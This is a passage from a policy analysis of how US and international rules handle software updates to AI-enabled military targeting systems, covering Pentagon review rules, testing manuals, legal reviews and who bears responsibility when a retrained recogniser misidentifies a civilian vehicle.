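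The reason for retraining can matter more than the resulting change. If the enemy has started disguising tanks with tyres, its countermeasures differ from those officials expected when they approved the weapon, even if the corrective update is tiny. But the rule on new senior reviews applies to modified weapons, so a unit that installs a correction might need a new review, while a unit that keeps flying the old software against disguised tanks would not. That gives people a reason to leave a known fault alone. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring monitoring of whether changes in the environment call for more testing, but testing isn't the same as asking senior officials to reconsider their approval.

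Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each change the model's answer on 2% of test images could together change it on as many as 20%. The directive's wording helps catch this because it compares a modified weapon with the approved one. Testers should also compare each version with the approved one, not just with the previous version.

A new target class is usually the clearest case. If engineers add mobile radars to the target list of a munition approved only for tanks, the approval no longer covers everything it can attack. Had officials approved it for "military vehicles", the approval might already cover the radars, which is a good reason to write approvals narrowly. The same kind of change is more worrying when it is hidden. Engineers might add pictures of self-propelled guns to the training images labelled "tank". The target list on the operator's screen would stay the same,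 but the munition would now attack self-propelled guns too. A tester could find this by running pictures of many vehicle types through the old and new versions.

The directive doesn't name anyone to decide whether a change is substantial. The services submit weapons for senior review, and if a service asks, a working group of Pentagon officials advises on whether a review is necessary. The service that wants an update therefore makes the first judgment about whether the update needs outside approval. It would be safer to put measurable limits in the original approval and have an independent tester certify that each new version stays within them. The three officials who conduct the senior review would then see only the updates that failed the test or that the test didn't cover.

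### Exemptions and urgent waivers

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

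The exemptions for defensive weapons cover those that select and engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not people. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and legal review.

Patriot in its automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for base defence. If so, an upgrade like the one that followed the 2003 shootdowns would not need senior review. It would depend mostly on ordinary testing, which did little to delay that upgrade's release. Self-defence against a missile leaves little time for human decisions, which is a reasonable ground for permitting autonomy but not for giving less scrutiny to an update months before the attack.

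The exemptions depend on how people intend to use a weapon, so a weapon can lose its exemption without any change to its software. For example, a commander who stopped requiring the operator's final decision on an Altius drone would turn it into an autonomous weapon. The directive requires the heads of US combatant commands to ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exempt uses, or modifies it for such use, without specific approval. This is the directive's firmest control on a change of permissions, because it covers new procedures as well as new software.

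Pentagon acquisition guidance is also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A natural extension would be to renew the record whenever an update adds a mode or removes a confirmation step.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review at the request of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or any of the three under secretaries involved. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date or require a review afterwards. But the waiver covers only senior review, so the services must still test changes and put them through legal review.

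Keeping the tests is the right priority when time is short, since a test can reveal a fault that senior officials would not see in a briefing. The missing expiry date is a more serious weakness because an emergency version could stay in service for years without the review it skipped. The deputy secretary could prevent this by limiting each waiver to a named area and, say, 30 days, and by requiring the normal review to start at once. Even then, a request to Washington may be too slow for a unit that needs new software within hours.

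### What the exclusion of unarmed systems means for the example fleet

Because its drones are unarmed, the example fleet could install a model that misplaces three times as many targets as the old one without any retesting, legal review or senior review under the directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so if the guns that rely on the drones' reports fire ordinary shells, every step from the drone's camera to the explosion can be outside the policy.

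This is tolerable because the artillery officer has to approve fire. If the unit let drone reports trigger fire automatically, the drone and guns together would seem to meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. A lawyer would have a strong argument that the combination needs senior review, but a programme office could reply that it has only connected an unarmed drone to an existing gun.

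CSIS would settle the argument by treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it is probably too broad a trigger for senior review, and a lighter rule would be easier to apply. If a plausible error in an update to an unarmed system could change what a weapon hits, the update could require an independent comparison with the old version and a lawyer's opinion. Senior review could be required only when someone proposes to drop human approval of the attack.

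The fleet isn't completely unregulated, because Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's testing manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has no exclusion for unarmed ones.

| System | Senior review after a substantial change | Legal review under the directive | Retesting under the directive | Covered by Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects its own targets | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some kinds of AI |
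| Weapon whose operator selects the targets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some kinds of AI |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No | No | Yes, for some kinds of AI |

### What Manual 5000.101 requires after fielding

The manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires each programme manager to plan for the system's life after deployment, including choosing the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. For the example fleet, the triggers might be any new recognition model, the first missions over a type of terrain that the test images didn't include, or total losses reaching the level for notifying the update authority.

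Test plans must also state when, how and how often engineers train the models, what testing should follow, and how the models and data have changed between versions. An independent set of test data, which developers never see, should include unfamiliar conditions and grow over time. In the example, images from the first snowy week would go into that set, so every later version would have to handle them.

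The manual sets two further requirements that come close to the alerts and rollbacks a drone unit needs. Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift" and support the monitoring of fielded systems, with examples including automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to earlier versions or safer modes. This is the clearest official support for such tools in the Pentagon's published rules. But the tools are only examples of what testers should support, so a programme could probably comply without having all of them. The manual also sets no threshold for unacceptable drift.

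Engineers often compress or convert a model to run on a smaller computer, and the manual also requires testers to consider how this affects the model's performance. A version record could easily miss the change, because the model may keep the same name and version number. A recogniser that passed its tests on a large drone might become less accurate after engineers shrink it for a small one, so the custodian should record the two as different versions.

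The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, as well as generative AI and other advanced methods. The Pentagon intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual covers the example fleet's recogniser because it learns from labelled images. If the drones also had a search planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, the manual would not cover updates to it. The directive's testing rules would still apply to such a planner on an armed drone, but only the Pentagon's general testing rules would apply on an unarmed one.

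In 2024, that exclusion reflected testers' lack of good methods. It has become harder to defend as a long-term arrangement because the presidential memorandum calls for the military to have the most advanced AI models "without delay". The memorandum also calls for standard AI testing methods, due for submission in early October 2026. Those might fill the gap if they cover updates as well as new systems.

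The manual is probably still in force, as no public notice of its cancellation has been found. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the manual's parent instruction, which has the same date as the manual, and records changes to other policies as late as April 2026.

### Who is left to do the testing?

Much of the directive's retesting depends on instructions from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Everstine reports in *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a significant reduction in that office in May 2025. The office still exists, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a continuing mission to provide rigorous, independent evaluations. But a rule that calls for testing "as directed" by an office becomes weaker if the office has too few people to give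 directions.

The office that oversees responsible AI is also understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports on a GAO audit. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. This matters for weapons because officials conducting a senior review must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with that plan.

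GAO has separately made 13 recommendations on test policy, such as involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly with virtual copies of a system, and gathering input from users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated testing and user input would suit field updates particularly well, because a weapon that changes every few weeks has no final version to test.

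The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may complicate the division of duties. It wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities" and that its mission includes rapidly building and adapting uncrewed systems. The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing changes and arranging legal reviews. It mainly requires combatant commands to use weapons as approved. If the new command both builds and operates drones, the rewritten directive should state whether the command is also responsible for testing and legal reviews, and who outside the command checks its updates.

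### Changes by suppliers

The presidential memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can, without federal knowledge and approval, "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on. The government must also ensure that they can't disable or degrade such a system or prevent its use. The rule covers any AI system that people depend on for their missions, so it applies to the unarmed example fleet as well as armed drones.

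The ban on unapproved changes is sensible for updates, because a supplier shouldn't be able to send a new recognition model to the drones without telling the artillery officer. But the memorandum doesn't define "materially", and a supplier might honestly regard a small bug fix as immaterial. Contracts could avoid this dispute by requiring notice of every change, since a custodian can detect even a one-character difference by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. The government could then require formal approval only for changes that affect what the system does.

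The memorandum also doesn't state who gives the government's approval, so a contracting officer who had never seen a test result could apparently satisfy the clause. The clause therefore prevents secret changes but doesn't ensure that anyone has tested the approved ones. A separate passage calls for rigorous testing of AI systems, but it doesn't require testing for each modification.

The ban on disabling systems is more contentious. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that an AI company couldn't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. The background is a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company after it rejected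 contract changes. Those changes would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The government has a good operational argument that a commander shouldn't have to worry about a supplier switching off a system during a battle, whatever the supplier's motive. But the supplier's engineers may be the first to learn that a model is dangerously wrong. If they discover that it misplaces targets over snow, the memorandum's rule lets them warn the unit but not stop the software themselves. To replace the safeguard this rule removes, contracts should require immediate notice of serious faults, and the military should have someone on duty with the power to pause the affected function.

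### The case for speed

The administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers while competitors kept deploying their own AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes surging demand for these systems and presents faster adoption as compatible with keeping them robust and controllable. The privacy organisation EPIC is much more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and considers the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties to be lip service.

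The case for speed is strong when a tested correction is waiting for delivery, as at Dhahran. But the delay there came mostly from wartime transport, so it does little to support cutting reviews. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many modified weapons have gone through senior review, or how long the reviews took. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the process seriously hinders updates or is a rare inconvenience. Publishing even the number of reviews and their average length would improve the debate over the rewrite.

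Software production is also getting faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. If AI helps developers produce candidate versions more quickly, testers and lawyers will have more versions to check. The 2023 directive's approvals apply in addition to other Pentagon requirements, so a programme that follows the software guidance would still need senior review for a substantial change to an autonomous weapon.

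Congress could write some of these rules into law so that they couldn't be rewritten every year. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, the Arms Control Association reported in its July issue. To become law, those rules would have to pass both chambers in the same form and would normally need the president's signature. A statute would be harder to weaken than a directive, but also harder to correct, so it would be poorly suited to technical limits such as an acceptable error rate. It could more usefully require an independent test of every new targeting model and annual figures on waivers.

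### When is modified software a new weapon under international law?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, so its legal reviews of modifications rest mainly on Pentagon policy.

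The treaty doesn't define "new". In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that states should also review an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function. This test works well for some updates. An update that allows a munition to choose its own targets alters its function, while one that corrects a bridge on its map doesn't.

The retrained recogniser may need a new legal review even though its function is still to recognise tanks. The original review depended on how reliably the weapon distinguished tanks from civilian vehicles, so its conclusion may no longer hold if the error rate rises from 1% to 4%. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the weapon isn't new because its function hasn't changed. That argument is weaker, because the law of war protects civilians from a weapon's effects, whatever its designers call its function.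 But requiring a full legal review after every retraining would be unworkable. Lawyers could instead approve a range of environments, targets and error rates, and review the weapon again if a tester finds that a version falls outside that range.

Article 36 may also apply to some unarmed systems, because "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". A drone that finds targets for artillery is arguably part of a method of warfare, especially if gun crews rely on its reports. A state that reads the phrase narrowly would review the guns but not the software that finds their targets.

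Britain is a party to the protocol and has a separate policy for military AI. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is its main policy on dependable AI. It isn't limited to weapons, so it would cover a British version of the example fleet even though the fleet is unarmed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report by the senior officers responsible for putting such policy into practice. A general AI policy complements a legal review but doesn't replace it, since dependable software can still direct an unlawful attack.

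There are no international rules specifically for autonomous weapons yet. A growing number of states and organisations want these weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draft them, and that governments haven't decided whether they will be legally binding.

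A programme that retrains and deploys a model every 12 days, like the one the US Navy's supplier describes, could release about 60 models in the two years before the experts finish. Rules that applied only when a state first adopts a weapon would cover the first of those models and might never cover the rest. The drafters could avoid that by requiring states to keep checking a weapon against the conditions of its approval for as long as its software can change.

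## Who is answerable when an update, or a failure to update, causes harm?

Suppose a drone in the example fleet reports a family's van as a military truck, the artillery officer approves the fire mission, and the shells kill four people. Who should answer for the deaths depends on how the error arose and on the kind of responsibility. A person can deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone.

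### Five kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who can bear it | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Anyone involved | Did the person know enough, and have enough control, to have acted differently? |
| Criminal liability | An individual | Did the person commit a defined crime with the state of mind it requires? |
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | Did the superior know, or have reason to know, of subordinates' crimes and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them? |
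| State responsibility | A state | Is the act attributable to the state, and did it breach the state's legal obligations? |
| Contractor's liability | A company | Did the company break its contract, supply a defective product or fail to take reasonable care, and does it have a legal defence? |

Criminal liability is usually hard to establish after a genuine mistake. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. An officer who mistakes a civilian van for a military truck does not intend to attack civilians. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US military investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because the crew hadn't known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary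 penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

An officer who fires knowing that the reports are often wrong is in a worse legal position, since the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict for some unlawful attacks. National law can also punish negligence. But in some cases legal and moral responsibility won't coincide, which *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls an accountability gap.

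A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they did that and were still wrong, the state may have no legal duty to pay compensation, though it can choose to.

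A contractor's liability depends mostly on national law and can be difficult to enforce. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over defective designs. To be protected, the supplier has to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the supplier warned of any dangers only it knew about. Claims arising from combat face a further obstacle. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, a US appeals court rejected the families' claims against both the government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system.

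### One event, four causes

The van's occupants die in the same way in each version below, but different people could have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who knew | Who could have acted | Who had authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved update caused the error | Nobody knew of the error, but the tester knew that few test images showed vans | Developer, tester, update authority | Update authority |
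| The commander ignored an alert | Unit commander | Unit commander | Unit commander, who could pause the fleet or roll back |
| The threshold was too high to raise an alert | The custodian had the records; the commander had received no alert | Custodian, commander, update authority | Update authority, who had agreed to the threshold |
| A contractor changed the software secretly | The contractor's engineers | The contractor; the custodian, by checking the files | The update authority, whom nobody had asked |

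Suppose the update authority saw, before approving the update, that the new model had correctly identified all 12 vans in the test set. That is weak evidence, because a model that gets one van in ten wrong would still have a 28% chance of passing (0.9^12). If the tester pointed this out and the update authority still approved the model for use in towns, the update authority bears most of the moral responsibility. If the testing was thorough and the error was very rare, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Criminal liability is unlikely in either case.

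The update authority can be just as blameworthy for refusing or delaying a good update. If the old model made the mistake after a tested correction had waited two weeks, the authority needs a good reason for the delay and should have restricted the old model's use in the meantime.

The strongest case against any one person is against the commander who dismissed the alert. Three days before the attack, a ground observer confirmed that the model had mistaken another van for a truck. The commander received an alert, marked it as a false alarm without asking anyone and kept the drones flying. The commander knew of the danger and could have paused target reporting within minutes.

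In the high-threshold version, the system was set to alert the commander after five confirmed misidentifications in a month, and there had been three. The commander may not have known about them. But if the commander asked to raise the threshold from one to five because the alerts were a nuisance, and the update authority agreed, both share the blame. The custodian's share depends on whether the job included passing on such records.

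In the last version, the contractor sent a "bug fix" that also changed how the recogniser handled vans. The contractor bears the most responsibility, and the protection in *Boyle* would probably fail because the government had never approved the altered software. Whether a contractor that departs from military instructions can still use the protection for combat claims has been disputed in US courts. The custodian may also be at fault if the unit's rules required a check of the files before each flight. The state remains responsible for any violation because its gunners fired the shells.

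The artillery officer's responsibility depends on what the officer could check. If the report came with a clear picture of a van and the officer had ten minutes to look at it, a software error is a poor excuse. If the officer had 20 seconds and a blurred image, the person who set up the work that way may deserve more of the blame.

### What does an alert prove about a commander's knowledge?

Under Article 86 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and didn't take all feasible measures to stop it.

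Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" of them. Civilian superiors, such as a contractor's managers, can be responsible only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes. An ambiguous warning might therefore be enough to hold a commander responsible but not a manager.

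*Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a 2021 note from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out several settled points. A superior is not automatically guilty of a subordinate's crime, because command responsibility is not strict liability. The superior must have had real power over the subordinate and failed to take reasonable steps within that power. A prosecutor can prove the superior's knowledge from the circumstances but can't presume it. Customary law contains a similar rule for international and civil wars, which matters for the United States because it is a party to neither treaty.

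The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted fairly general warnings as notice. In a judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a resource on international criminal law, it required only information that would alert a superior to the risk of crimes and the need to enquire further.

Applying these rules to software alerts requires some inference. An alert about six lost drones gives the commander no information about crimes. An alert about a misidentified van is more relevant, but the error is the software's, and software isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. If the artillery officer then fires in good faith, there is probably no crime for which the commander could bear command responsibility. The alert would matter more as evidence about the commander's own conduct, because a commander who knows of the fault and orders the missions to continue unchanged has failed to take an obvious precaution.

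Command responsibility would be a serious possibility if the artillery officer acted recklessly. Suppose the officer approves 60 reports in ten minutes without opening the images, and the system alerts the commander, who does nothing. The officer's conduct may be criminal, and the commander had notice of it. That seems a natural reading of the law, but no international court appears to have ruled on alerts from such automated monitoring.

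The update authority is probably not the gunners' superior for this purpose. According to the ICRC, tribunals ask whether a person had the material ability to prevent and punish crimes. The update authority can block a software version but usually can't discipline the gunners.

### Would commanders prefer not to know?

Each alert is dated evidence that a commander received a warning. If a commander receives 20 alerts in a year and 14 are false, a prosecutor will still concentrate on the one that came before a fatal incident. A cautious commander might conclude that fewer alerts would be safer for them, though not necessarily for others.

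It is disputed whether ignorance protects a superior from responsibility. In a 2009 brief to the International Criminal Court, Amnesty International argued that customary law punishes superiors who are on notice of crimes but gives them no active duty to seek information. According to the ICRC note, a superior who fails to stay informed can also be responsible. Article 28's "should have known" seems to require more than the customary rule. In 2009, judges in the early stages of the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read it as requiring commanders to actively find out what their troops were doing. Bemba's conviction and later acquittal were decided on other issues, so the case didn't settle the point.

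Commanders have an incentive to avoid alerts, but it is weaker than it looks. Raising a threshold leaves a record too, and a commander who raised it just after an embarrassing alert would have trouble explaining why. An alert also poses much less risk to a commander who responds sensibly. In its Čelebići judgment, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that superiors are responsible only for failing to take measures within their "material possibility". A commander who adds a second analyst within the hour and asks the custodian to investigate has a good defence, even if those steps prove inadequate.

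The law might also give a headquarters an incentive to collect too many alerts. Officers who received 200 a day could plausibly argue that nobody could have drawn the right conclusion in the circumstances.

Armies can reduce both temptations. The system should also report any confirmed misidentification of a civilian to a second office, and inspectors should judge commanders by how they respond to alerts, not by how many they receive.

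### Can there be nobody to blame?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines could cause harm for which no one can fairly take the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reaches this conclusion in five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the results when it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.
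3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither of them can reliably predict its behaviour.
4. Human supervision often can't restore control, because the machine works too fast or has better information than the supervisor.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow's premise is that someone must be justly answerable for each death, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He argues that programmers aren't responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices they couldn't predict. Blaming the commander would be unfair, because orders influence a truly autonomous weapon but don't determine what it does. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something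 that can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, and compares them to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them.

For present systems, the weakest step in Sparrow's argument is excusing the commander. A commander who orders artillery fire answers for that decision even when shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this, and thinks the comparison fails only when a weapon really chooses its own targets for its own reasons. The example fleet's recogniser labels images and has no aims. But Sparrow also describes a case much closer to the fleet, in which a pilot makes the final decision but relies on an AI system to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot, just as it may be unfair to blame the artillery officer.

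Most field updates don't create the kind of machine Matthias had in mind, because engineers retrain a model at a base, test it and then freeze it so that it doesn't learn during a mission. If each version comes with an accurate account of what it does badly, someone can still know enough to be responsible. When the software changes but the manual doesn't, the resulting gap is avoidable, and the people who failed to update the manual can answer for it. Drones that teach each other new behaviour in flight would fit his argument much better, because they could change before anyone had described or tested the result.

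### Three ways to close the gap

The simplest answer is that the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for what it does. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Robillard, 2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". After several updates, however, the person who first deployed the weapon may know little about the version in use. Each decision to install a version, or to keep flying one after a serious alert, should therefore count as a new decision to deploy it.

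Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, and that this can solve Sparrow's problem. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* adds that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. Those doctrines fit deliberate misuse better than an unintended error in a recogniser.

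If five people each contributed a little to the van's misidentification, each person's moral responsibility needn't be limited to a fifth. A tester who hid a bad result and a commander who ignored an alert could both be fully to blame for the same deaths. The case is harder if all five made small, understandable mistakes. It may then be fairer for the state to compensate the family and correct the process than to look for someone to blame.

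Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior military or political figure sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as one of the conditions of holding a prestigious office. They acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They don't endorse using the weapons.

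A minister's prior consent to take responsibility is a good basis for duties such as explaining an attack publicly, apologizing or resigning, but a poor basis for criminal punishment, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't supply the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. Updates also weaken the consent, since a minister who accepted responsibility for one version hasn't agreed to a later one that nobody described. The minister should sign for named versions and permissions for a limited time, and should have the power to refuse a renewal.

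### Operators who absorb the blame

In practice, the danger may be that the wrong person is blamed, rather than nobody. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator with little control over an automated system can bear the moral and legal consequences of its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases involves a delay in replacing sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They reacted wrongly and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

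A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her correctly. Uber's system had also disabled the car's standard automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

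Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a faulty radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. An army might therefore avoid some unfair accusations by examining the software before naming a culprit.

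Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and concerns public blame more than court judgments, so it can't show how often this happens. The operators weren't always blameless, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television programme. But the artillery officer, as the last person to approve the attack, is in a similar position, and an update can make it worse by replacing familiar errors with unfamiliar ones.

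Testing can make this unfairness harder to see. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself fails, only the pilot is left to blame. Likewise, if a recogniser passes its image test, the officer could look like the only fault in the system. Testers should therefore also measure how often the officer and the new model together approve a wrong target.

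### What meaningful human control requires

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for keeping people responsible, called tracking and tracing. Neither requires a person to approve every attack, and having a person present isn't enough if they merely press a button when a light comes on.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to them. If people want to spare civilian vehicles, the system should behave differently when the vehicle in front of it is civilian. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, because most of its wolf pictures had snow in them. A new recogniser might identify military trucks by the muddy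 tracks around them, then mistake a van on a muddy farm for a military truck. Since retraining can change which features a model relies on, testers need to check tracking again for every new version, using pictures that separate the vehicle from its usual surroundings.

Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if the developers know the model is bad at recognising vans but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the model.

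After an update, it may no longer be possible to trace responsibility for harm to someone who understands the system, because the responsible person may understand only the old version. This can happen without anyone noticing. Before approving an update, the update authority could be required to describe in writing the situations in which the new version is most likely to fail and to accept responsibility for allowing its use there, since an authority who can't do this isn't ready to approve it.

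These conditions are philosophical and have no legal force. Meeting them doesn't ensure good behaviour, since a commander could have full control of a weapon and use it to commit a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how reliable a system must be to count as tracking the right reasons.

### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the van's destruction could distinguish the four versions only if the army had kept the right records:

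- the exact software version on the drone, with a digital fingerprint of its files, and a log of every connection the contractor made;
- all test results, including failed attempts and the number of images of each kind;
- every alert, with the time, the people who received it, when they opened it and what they did;
- each threshold change, with the old and new values, the person who requested it and the reason;
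- each approval, refusal or delay of an update, with the reasons and the evidence the decision-maker saw;
- the target report and image exactly as the artillery officer saw them, and the time available to check them.

Investigators could then run the original image through the old and new models. If both classify the van as a truck, the update probably didn't cause the misidentification, though it may still have changed the drone's route or the confidence required for a report. If only the new model does, the investigators would have strong evidence that the update caused the error and could examine how it passed its tests.

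In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms mainly in civil emergencies, Longo (2026) warns that logs and formal reviews may demonstrate control on paper without supporting human judgment. An officer who expects an inquiry may write "reviewed and approved" beside every decision. Recording what was on the screen and how long the officer had to look at it lets investigators test that statement.

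Secrecy can also obstruct an investigation, because test scores can reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy and a contractor may claim that its code is a trade secret. Before accepting the software, the army should make sure the contract guarantees investigators access. An independent inspector with security clearance could examine the full records and publish the conclusions without the sensitive details. The army could also give an outside office a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but investigators could use it later to detect any alteration.

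If the drone never returned, the inquiry must rely on records kept elsewhere, such as the software version the unit logged before take-off and the image and confidence score the drone sent with its target report. Investigators might still be unable to tell whether the recogniser failed or an enemy deceived the sensor. A criminal court shouldn't then assume that the operator was at fault. The state, which chose what the drone would record and transmit, could compensate the family without waiting for proof of who caused the error.
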